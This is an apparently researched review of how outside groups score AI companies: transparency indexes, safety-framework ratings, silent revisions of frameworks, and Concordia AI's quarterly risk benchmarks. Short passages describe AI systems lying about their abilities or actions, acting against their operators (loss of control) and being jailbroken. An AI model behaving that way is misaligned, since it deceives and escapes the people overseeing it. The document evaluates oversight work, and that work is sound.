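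Each company then sees its scores and has a week to respond, and emails and meetings often follow. On average, companies corrected, clarified or updated their information on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the average final score. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Companies that ignored the team's emails lost the chance to raise their scores in this way.

### The 2025 scores and whom they cover

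The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team wrote reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out. The last column of the table shows the points on 22 indicators that bear most directly on safety, which cover risks, safeguards in the model, safeguards for products built on it, and monitoring after release.

| Company | Model scored | Who wrote the report | Score out of 100 | Safety-related points out of 22 |
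|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 | 21 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 | 15 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Index team | 46 | 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 | 11 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 | 14 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 | 17 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 | 7 |
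| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Index team | 26 | 2 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Index team | 18 | 8 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Index team | 14 | 2 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Index team | 14 | 2 |

These scores average 40.69, matching the published average. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage, but the average is 40.69 only with the scores they give elsewhere, 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta.

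Ten companies were not scored, and Wan and colleagues name nine of them. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Stability AI didn't reply. 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One company said it was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer.

Microsoft declined to submit a report and has no score, while xAI also submitted none but shares last place. The average therefore combines seven companies that volunteered with six that the team picked, so it isn't an estimate for the industry. It is even less useful as a figure for frontier developers, because the three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses and aren't in the AI Safety Index. Without those three, the average is about 30.

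The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the rest averaged 25. Part of the gap is probably a real difference in openness. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something public, such as downloadable model weights, so that it matters less who writes the report. Every company scored on two of the six. On the other four, the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 2.6 points and the rest averaged 1.5. But writing the report also raises a company's score directly. On 59% of the indicators about what goes into a model, only self-written reports scored, in some cases for things like an organisation chart that an outside searcher could hardly have found.

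Judging each company by one flagship model also affects the scores. In 2024 Mistral's disclosures covered Mistral 7B, which anyone could download. In 2025 they covered Medium 3, which Mistral keeps on its own servers. Mistral still offered downloadable models, but they didn't count toward its 2025 score.

IBM scored 95 partly because of the kind of model it builds. IBM put the total cost of a model in its Granite 3 family at $10 million. A company gives away much less by describing a model like that than one at the frontier, and Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power. OpenAI could disclose more than it does, but IBM's score doesn't show that OpenAI would give away as little by doing so.

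### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) presented the fall in the average score as a decline in disclosure. The title of the researchers' announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), had encouraged this reading, although the text mentions that the criteria had changed. Exame noted the change and advised caution.

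Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same in the revision. Another 55 were new, and the team made the remaining 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Some became much stricter. The old rule on capabilities accepted "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", which in practice could be as vague as "text generation". A company that published the same description in both years could have lost the point for that indicator.

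The list of companies also changed, as five of the 14 scored in 2024 dropped out and four new ones came in. The fall in scores therefore reflects the new criteria, the new list of companies and changes in what companies chose to disclose.

A publisher can separate these effects by scoring the same companies under both sets of criteria. Suppose an index covers companies A and B in its first year, then adds company C and adopts stricter criteria in its second:

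| | Year 1, old criteria | Year 2, old criteria | Year 2, new criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 70 | 64 | 50 |
| Company B | 50 | 48 | 30 |
| Company C | not covered | not scored | 10 |
| Average of A and B | 60 | 56 | 40 |
| Published average | 60 | none | 30 |

The published average falls from 60 to 30. Under the old criteria, the average for A and B falls only from 60 to 56, so changes in their behaviour account for 4 points of the drop. Their year 2 disclosures average 56 under the old criteria and 40 under the new ones, so the change in criteria accounts for another 16. Adding C lowers the average from 40 to 30, which accounts for the last 10.

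The double scoring also lets the publisher link the two series. Multiplying old scores by 40/56 puts them roughly on the new scale, so the 60 from year 1 becomes about 43, which readers can compare with the new score of 40. Statisticians link price indexes in a similar way when they change the basket of goods. Linking works best when the new criteria affect all companies about equally. Here they lower A's score by 14 points and B's by 18, so the linked series is more reliable for the average than for either company.

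Wan and colleagues did only part of this. They compared the nine companies scored in both years and examined what those companies had disclosed on the nine unchanged indicators. But they don't report scores for the same disclosures under both sets of criteria. Readers can therefore estimate how much the change in the set of companies affected the scores, but they can't separate the effect of the revised criteria from changes in the companies' behaviour.

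Changes in the list of companies account for roughly two-thirds of the 17-point fall. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a drop of 5 or 6 points. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, which pulled the 2025 average down to 41. The five companies that left had averaged more than 60, which had pushed the 2024 average up to 58.

Even the remaining 5 or 6 points partly reflect who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025. The other seven companies wrote their own in both years, and their scores fell by less than 2 points on average. Some of those scores changed much more, with IBM rising by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and OpenAI by 14.

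Frontier developers did worse than the nine-company average suggests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all scored lower in 2025, and their average fell from 52 to 38. It is unknown how much of the drop is due to stricter criteria, but some of it surely reflects a real decline in transparency. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Its earlier disclosure also described how reviewers and automated systems catch misuse and when the company bans users, while its o3 system card has far less on the subject. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4.

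The simplest improvement would be to publish the points that the nine companies earned each year on the nine unchanged indicators. This would cover only a small part of the index, but the results would be comparable between years. Linking the full scores afterwards is harder, because the 2025 reports lack answers to the dropped questions and the 2024 reports lack answers to the new ones. The next time the team changes its criteria, it could ask a few companies to answer both the old and new questions.

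### How old the disclosures are

The team began designing the edition's indicators in January 2025, chose the models in May, scored the reports in July and August, and received companies' responses in August and September. Stanford HAI announced the results on 9 December. If companies could update their disclosures until the end of September, the reporting lag was about ten weeks.

On publication day, the assessed models had been out for 37 weeks (Gemini 2.5), 34 weeks (o3) and 29 weeks (Claude 4), counting from each model's first public release. OpenAI had since released GPT-5 in August, and Google and Anthropic had released Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. These newer models did not affect the scores.

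If a new edition came out every year with a ten-week lag, readers would rely on evidence that was 36 weeks old on average, about five times as long as a leading model typically stays in the lead. The actual gaps between editions have been about 7 and 19 months. Readers in early December 2026 are using scores for models that the team chose a year and a half earlier.

The delay matters less for company policies, such as whistleblower protection, than for facts about a particular model. The team could therefore keep the full assessment yearly and check a short list of disclosures, such as risk tests and safeguards, whenever a company releases a new flagship model.

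### Whether the index changes what it measures

Changing companies' behaviour was always one of the index's aims. When the first edition came out, Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped the ranking would motivate companies to become more transparent.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the team searched for public information itself for the first edition, while for the second it asked companies to send reports that it would publish. Both editions used the same 100 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Companies disclosed information that had not been public on an average of 16.6 indicators. This information earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer about half their points. Because it appeared in reports written for the index, the index almost certainly caused much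 of the improvement.

This is good for the public, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. The rise between 2023 and 2024 mostly shows that companies will reveal more when researchers ask them directly and publish a ranking, not that they had become more open in general.

A company can't easily raise its Index score without improving anything, as people can by preparing for many tests, because it has to publish something to get a point. But what it publishes can be useless, which is partly why the team tightened the criteria in 2025. The team also gave companies sample answers for the first time, and IBM's disclosures followed the format of the samples almost throughout.

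Asking companies for information also leads some of them to explain why they don't disclose it, which lets readers judge their reasons. Google acknowledged that it doesn't disclose information for 30 indicators and gave reasons for some of them. For example, it argued that exact figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods.

The pressure seems to have weakened. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%. The five Frontier Model Forum members it scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all placed near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, the index can discourage extreme secrecy but gives frontier developers little reason to match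 IBM.

### What a transparency score says about safety

The total score is a poor guide even to what companies disclose about safety. OpenAI ranks seventh overall but second, behind IBM, on the 22 safety-related indicators. Its low total comes mainly from the other 78, where it earned 18 points, including none of the nine for computing power. Anthropic's 11-point lead over OpenAI comes entirely from those other indicators. The index weights all indicators equally, so disclosing a figure for water use earns as much as publishing a risk evaluation. That is reasonable for an index of general transparency but not for a measure of safety.

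Another limit is that developers earn the safety-related points for disclosure, regardless of what it reveals. A developer that reports alarming test results can earn the same point as one that reports reassuring results. The points also don't measure the quality of the tests.

The individual indicators are more useful than the overall scores. Of the 13 companies, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release. Three companies published evidence on how well their safeguards work, and only IBM gave outsiders enough to repeat its risk tests. For most of the other models, outsiders had little basis for judging a company's claim that its model was safe.

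The index counts only what the public can see, so a company could tell regulators more each year and still lose points. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on non-public disclosure.

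## Scoring safety frameworks and tracking their revisions

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling severe risks from their models. Four more companies have since made the same promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

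Safety frameworks are public, so assessors can all work from the same version, but it is hard to judge what the text commits a company to. For example, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, but this kind of count does not distinguish firm promises from heavily hedged ones.

### Scoring frameworks against practice in other industries

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks available in October 2025 against 65 weighted criteria. The team is from SaferAI, the nonprofit whose criteria the AI Safety Index uses for its Safety Frameworks domain. They adapted their criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards and security, and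 governance (who makes the decisions and who checks them).

Each criterion has a checklist and a seven-step scale. One criterion requires a company to define, at least in words, the most risk it is willing to accept in each area.

| Score | What the framework offers | Result on this criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 10% | Nothing, or a bare acknowledgement | Four companies, including Google DeepMind (10%) |
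| 25% | Limited information | Five companies |
| 50% | Decent information with important gaps | OpenAI and xAI |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps | Meta |
| 90% or 100% | Comprehensive or exemplary treatment | No company |

Meta described the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each risk area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI named a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage for deliberate misuse, but not for loss of control over an AI system. Google DeepMind referred to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

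The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI got 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The scores are low partly because the standard is aspirational. Even a framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score only 54%. That is still three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

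Copying the best existing answers would help companies most in governance, where those answers add up to a score of 75%, compared with only 39% in risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow audits and risk committees from older industries, but that nobody may yet know how to set and justify an acceptable level of risk from advanced AI.

Outsiders can check the arithmetic, which they couldn't fully do for the AI Safety Index. For all twelve companies, the average of the four dimension scores matches the overall score after rounding. It is less clear whether another team would award the same marks. One researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results. Nobody rescored the frameworks without seeing the first marks, so there is no measure of how often scorers agree. The team published over 100,000 words of reasons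 and suggestions, including quotations from the frameworks, which readers can use to contest any mark.

Careful readers disagree about these texts. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% for its policy on halting development, which tied with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for the highest score given. METR didn't include xAI among the eight companies with such a policy. xAI had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, and one reader could reasonably give partial credit for that while another gave none.

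SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. The team disclosed this, but it would have been better to have someone outside SaferAI score G42.

SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, whereas AILabWatch and the AI Safety Index both put Google DeepMind well ahead. This is mainly because SaferAI scored only what each framework commits a company to, and Google DeepMind's relies heavily on words like "may". The other two also considered research and system cards, as SaferAI had in its 2024 ratings. Leaving these out stops companies from gaining marks just by publishing a lot, but readers can't compare SaferAI's new scores with its old ones.

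### Turning White House promises into yes-or-no questions

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies also agreed to eight commitments drawn up by the White House, including testing models before release and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these commitments.

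The scoring uses 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question taken from the commitments' original wording. One is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Only material the company itself had published by 31 December 2024 could earn a yes. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed about a year after most of the others.

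The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure can't be right. The commitment has three indicators, so the sixteen companies could earn 48 points in total. Eleven companies earned none and no company earned all three, so together they earned at most 10 of the 48 points, or 21%.

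Answering the yes-or-no questions still required judgement. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%. That is about halfway between the agreement expected by chance and perfect agreement, compared with three-quarters of the way for the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

Much of the trouble came from vague promises. The companies had committed to "protecting children", for instance, without specifying how. Meta got the point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and audio so that people can recognise them, partly because companies that make neither got the points automatically.

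Seven of the eight commitments didn't include a promise to publish anything, so a company scored "no" on one of them may still have kept it. The evidence was also more than seven months old when the study was published in August 2025.

### Why a single reading misses change

Once a company revises its safety framework, earlier scores no longer describe its current policy. In the nine months after SaferAI's cut-off, six of the twelve companies it scored, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, issued a total of eleven new versions. By July 2026, half of SaferAI's scores therefore applied to outdated versions.

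Scoring the new versions would not be enough to track revisions, because gains and losses can cancel out in the total score, as Anthropic's did in the AI Safety Index. A change may also be too small to lower a mark from 50% to 25%.

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were assessing them. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in August it wrote only that it might give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Either company may have had good reasons, but without a record of what changed and why, outsiders can hardly tell whether it was learning from experience or lowering its standards.

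### The silent revision rate

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) proposed a way to measure how much of this change a company leaves readers to find for themselves. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of the twelve frameworks, along with any lists of changes, blog posts or marked-up copies the companies had published about their revisions. Seven companies had issued more than one numbered or dated version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and tracked 710 individual commitments, including new ones, across them.

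A change counts as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the company is bound, what it will disclose or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength isn't.

Zhu then considered what someone would learn about each material change from the company's own account and nothing else. If the account makes clear that the commitment changed and in which direction, the change is announced. If it names the commitment or its general topic but not the direction or substance, the change is partially announced. Otherwise the change is silent. Let *M* be the number of material changes, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number that are silent:

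strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient silent revision rate = *S* / *M*

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision contained 32 material changes. Its blog post fully announced 8 of them, partially announced 11, and did not mention 13. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is 24/32, or 75%. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 13/32, or 41%.

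One of the partially announced changes concerned AI that speeds up AI research. The old threshold was progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", while the new one refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but did not mention that it had removed the 2x figure from this one.

### What companies leave out

Companies published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no accounts and so has no rate of silent changes. Across the eight pairs, Zhu found 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent under the strict standard and 30% under the lenient one. Only one account, the list that Google DeepMind published with its April 2026 revision, announced more than half of the changes.

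Long explanations don't seem to make accounts of revisions much more complete. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its framework in February 2026, yet 58 of the 86 material changes still counted as unmentioned under the strict standard. It explained at length why it had given up its promise to pause development unilaterally, but never mentioned that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave less out, but eight pairs are too few to establish the pattern.

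A redline, a copy with every edit marked, does much better than a written summary. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions. (Zhu writes "seven", but lists nine versions, which makes eight revisions.) For the step from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline showed all five material changes, while two of them counted as silent under the strict standard when judged by Anthropic's written summaries. A redline still doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones, and for those two changes it didn't make clear whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

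Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the existing commitments that changed materially became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. If the 173 new commitments are included, weakenings make up 48% of all material changes. Companies therefore usually weakened the commitments they revised, but the 75% doesn't show that their frameworks became weaker overall. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it strengthened the commitment in another way. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

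Companies were also less open about weakenings. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies mentioned the topic of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were vaguer about how the commitment had changed. This could be deliberate, or the people who write these accounts may be keener to describe what they added. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives.

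The difference is probably real, though less certain than it looks. Zhu's significance test treats every change as independent, but changes within one revision aren't. Seven of the eight pairs differ in the same direction, some only slightly. For Anthropic's version 3.0, the rates are 77% and 75%, and the second is based on only four strengthenings.

The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. If a company announces one change to a section and Zhu counts three changed commitments there, the other two may count as silent changes. Counting whole sections instead, and treating a section as announced if the company announced any change in it, lowers the strict rate from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%.

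### Whether another reader would get the same rate

Zhu released the documents, the coding rules, the code assigned to every commitment and the scripts, so anyone can reproduce the published numbers exactly, although repeating the coding itself is harder.

Zhu used a Claude model to help with the first round of coding, and later had the same model code all 710 commitments three more times without access to the earlier results. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was at least 0.90 on whether a change was material and whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment. It was 0.76 to 0.80 on whether the change was announced, partially announced or silent. High agreement doesn't show that the coding is correct, because the model may make the same mistake each time.

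Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. Their coding closely matched Zhu's on what had changed. Agreement on whether the company had announced the change was only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions.

No second person coded anything independently. Zhu, who had a hypothesis about the result, wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases, and acknowledges this as the study's most serious limitation. It matters most for the lenient rate, which fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu reviewed the cases where the repeated runs had disagreed with the existing codes, because many changes moved from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Readers can put a fair amount of weight on the claim that companies fail to announce most changes clearly, but much less on the exact figure of 30% for changes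 that go unmentioned.

Every model that did the coding also came from Anthropic, whose framework supplies 165 of the 392 changes behind the main result. There is no evidence that this biased the results, but the study badly needs two people to code the fifty-commitment sample. This would be easy to do, since Zhu has published the sample with instructions.

### Watching the pages continuously

Zhu's study came out in September 2026, almost two years after the oldest revision for which it gives a rate. Monitors of policy pages work much faster. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Zhu points out that the Watchtower provides no measure of how much change goes unannounced and no reliability test. Someone also still has to judge whether each logged edit matters.

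Monitors can also catch edits that a comparison of numbered versions would miss. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as spelling corrections. But in March 2025 Meta deleted a few words from the scope of its framework while keeping the label "version 1.1". After the change, the framework no longer covered models that match but do not exceed the most capable ones available.

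Old versions also disappear. Zhu had to take fourteen files from the Internet Archive and couldn't recover three earlier versions of a separate compliance document from Anthropic. Anthropic lists what it changed in that document, but outsiders can't check the list against the missing versions. A monitor that saved a copy at every edit would prevent such losses with little effort.

It therefore makes sense to rescore a framework whenever the company revises it. A monitor could flag an edit, a small team could identify the material changes within a few weeks, and assessors such as SaferAI could rescore only the criteria affected. Companies could do most of this work by publishing a redline with a list of the material changes, noting whether each one strengthens or weakens the framework. California and the EU already require companies to explain revisions, but not to list each commitment that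 changed.

### Written promises and actual conduct

Even a perfect record of every version would not show whether a company kept its promises. Stelling and colleagues found that on 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. One possible reason is that ambitious promises are easier to make when a company's models are unlikely to trigger them. The scores also don't measure whether a promised process is any good. A company can earn marks for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that models would reach it too late.

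xAI had committed to sharing the results of its safety evaluations, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card. The October assessment nevertheless gave xAI 75% for its commitment to disclose risks publicly, the joint highest mark of the twelve. As a reading of the framework, that mark may well be right.

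## Quarterly benchmark tests on the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, judges developers by how their models perform instead of by what the companies publish. It runs the same benchmarks on models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and posts the results on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform opened in late 2025 with a report for the third quarter of that year.

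The tests cover cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. Concordia AI built the platform because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and lack independent checks, while most outside evaluations happen only once and so can't show a trend.

### What the tests measure

Concordia AI separates tests of capability from tests of safety. A capability test shows how much a model could help someone do harm, so a high score is bad news. A safety test shows whether the model refuses dangerous requests, resists jailbreaks or tells the truth, so a high score is good news. The first report gave these results:

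| Test | What it measures | Type | Result in the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Capability | Best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval 2 | Exploiting flaws in software | Capability | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Security puzzles that require breaking into a system | Capability | Best score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
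| BioLP-Bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Capability | Four models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench, cloning | Planning DNA cloning experiments | Capability | Two models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench, SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Capability | Best model 71.5, human experts 79 |
| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge useful for chemical weapons | Capability | Scores rose slightly |
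| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology questions | Safety | 40% of models refused over 80% of prompts |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology questions | Safety | 15% of models refused over 80% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry questions | Safety | 30% of models refused over 80% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | Safety | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Honesty | Safety | Four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50 |

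Far more models passed the 80% mark on SciKnowEval than on SOSBench-Bio, although both test whether models refuse harmful biology questions. A model's safety score in biology therefore depends a good deal on how much each test counts.

The honesty test, MASK, is less directly related to its domain, loss of control. It checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt gives it a reason to lie, so honest mistakes don't count. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or actions. That is reasonable, but a model could answer every MASK question honestly and still take a dangerous action while working on its own for hours.

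### From test scores to a risk index

Each model gets a capability score and a safety score in each domain. Concordia AI combines them into a risk index, which is highest for capable models with weak safeguards. The simplest formula with this property is:

risk index = capability score × (1 − safety score / 100)

If a model's overall capability score were 71.5, the best published SeqQA score, the simple version of the index would give it a risk index of 14.3 (71.5 × 0.2) with a safety score of 80, and 35.8 with a safety score of 50. Concordia AI's own formula may weight the capability and safety scores differently.

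A model half as capable with no safeguards would also get an index of 35.8, but the two models are not equally worrying. If someone found a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard, the more capable model's index would double to 71.5, while the other's would stay the same. Readers therefore need to see the capability and safety scores as well as the index.

Concordia AI also identifies a Risk Pareto Frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. This comparison doesn't require weighting the two scores. In the first report, most of the models on the frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

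### Findings by developer and over time

In the first report, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk indexes in all four domains. For DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models, the indexes for cyber offence, biology and chemistry rose and then fell. The loss-of-control index rose sharply for xAI's Grok, as did the biology index for Tencent's Hunyuan.

Another benchmark-based comparison gave a similar result for Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on the AI Dashboard's index of risky capabilities, and concluded that it was the safest frontier model at the time. One set of tests can't support so strong a conclusion, but the agreement between the two comparisons gives some reason to believe the ranking.

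A model with dangerous abilities can still have a low risk index. OpenAI's o4-mini beat human experts at finding mistakes in biological protocols, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat them at planning cloning experiments. These models' low indexes in biology depend on their safeguards continuing to work.

Concordia AI's main finding was that risks had risen sharply in a year. The highest risk index any model had reached rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. However, this measure can't fall, even when newer models are less risky. If four successive models scored 20, 30, 24 and 22, it would rise from 20 to 30 and stay there.

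The record is still useful for judging misuse, because an attacker can choose the most dangerous model available and keep using a downloaded copy after the developer has released something safer. The median index of each quarter's new models would be a better measure of whether developers in general are becoming safer than the record, which is much less useful for that.

The later results are harder to interpret. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety in the loss-of-control domain had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indexes had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

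A severalfold rise would be very large, since the largest rise in the year covered by the first report was 50%. However, Concordia AI had just launched version 2.0 of the platform, and if the new version uses harder tests or a different scale, that could explain part of the rise. Until Concordia AI publishes scores for the same models under both versions, readers cannot conclude that the models have become several times as dangerous.

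### Whether the quarterly schedule has held

| Edition | Announced | Time since the end of the latest full quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Report for the third quarter of 2025 | Late 2025 | At most 13 weeks |
| Report for the first quarter of 2026 | 29 May 2026 | 59 days |
| Platform version 2.0 | Launched 19 July 2026, newsletter post on 12 August | 19 days at launch |

Concordia AI doesn't seem to have kept to the schedule. Any report it produced for the fourth quarter of 2025 attracted little notice. The newsletter carried no further post about the platform between 12 August and 24 November 2026, although a second-quarter report produced at the same pace as the May edition would have been due on 28 August. The platform is interactive, so Concordia AI could have added models without announcing them.

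A quarterly report with a lag of 59 days would leave the average reader with evidence about 105 days (15 weeks) old, which is roughly twice the median time that a leading model remains the leader. This assumes that the evidence ends with the quarter. The first report fits that assumption because it included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025.

Most of the delay in the AI Safety Index comes from the gap between editions, whereas more than half of the delay here would come from the lag. Cutting the lag to a month would bring the average age down to about 75 days, almost exactly the same as if Concordia AI published every month with the present lag. Shortening the lag looks easier, because computers can run and score most of the tests.

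### Whom the results represent

The platform covers more companies than the AI Safety Index, and its coverage of Chinese developers is especially useful because many of them publish little about their own tests. But figures such as "40% of models" count each model once, so a developer that releases five models affects the figure five times as much as a developer that releases one, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users counts the same as a model that hardly anyone uses.

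Concordia AI presumably has the same access to most closed models as any paying customer, so its results describe what an ordinary user can get from them. That is the right thing to measure for many kinds of misuse. The results don't show what a model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards, or how a more capable version behaves inside the company that developed it.

The first report found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were roughly equal to closed models in capability and safety, except that they scored notably lower in biology. However, an equal safety score means less for an open-weight model because users can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

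Scores also depend on settings such as reasoning effort. Concordia AI labels some results by setting, as in "GPT-5 (high)", which is good practice. The number of attempts also matters. A model with a 40% chance of solving a security puzzle in one attempt has a 78% chance of solving it at least once in three independent attempts. Attackers can usually try again, so a single-attempt test may greatly understate what they could do.

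Most of the benchmarks in the table are in English. A model might refuse a request in English but answer it in Chinese or Arabic, so the scores are weaker evidence of how models respond to users who write in other languages. Running a translated sample of the refusal tests would measure the difference with little extra work.

### Repeating the tests, and who pays for them

Researchers have published most of these benchmarks, so another team could run them. To reproduce the indexes, it would also need the instructions given to the models and the weights used to combine the results. Some safety tests use a second AI model to judge whether an answer was harmful, and a different judge model may rate the same answer differently.

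Repeating the tests is worthwhile partly because Concordia AI works with companies in the industry it monitors. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests for that assessment and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed on the fee beforehand, so the fee didn't depend on the results. Five of the contributors to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) work for Concordia AI, and three work for the Chinese developer Z.ai.

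None of this shows that Concordia AI favours either company, and the terms of the DeepSeek contract are sensible. Automated benchmarks also leave less room for favouritism than expert grades, but someone still chooses the tests and how to weight them. Publishing those choices before each round of testing would address most of the concern.

The DeepSeek assessment also shows that testing a single model can be slow. It came out on 26 November, and if "0813" stands for 13 August, the version it tested was already 15 weeks old.

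### The objection that safety scores track general ability

A more basic problem is that greater capability alone may raise a model's safety benchmark scores, because a more capable model interprets questions more accurately and makes fewer mistakes. Scores could then improve every quarter without any safety work.

Ren and colleagues examined this possibility in *Safetywashing* (2024). They calculated a single capabilities score for each of many language models from its results on ordinary capability benchmarks. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that best captures the differences between models. They then checked how closely the capabilities score tracked the results on each safety benchmark, and made a similar comparison with the computing power used in training.

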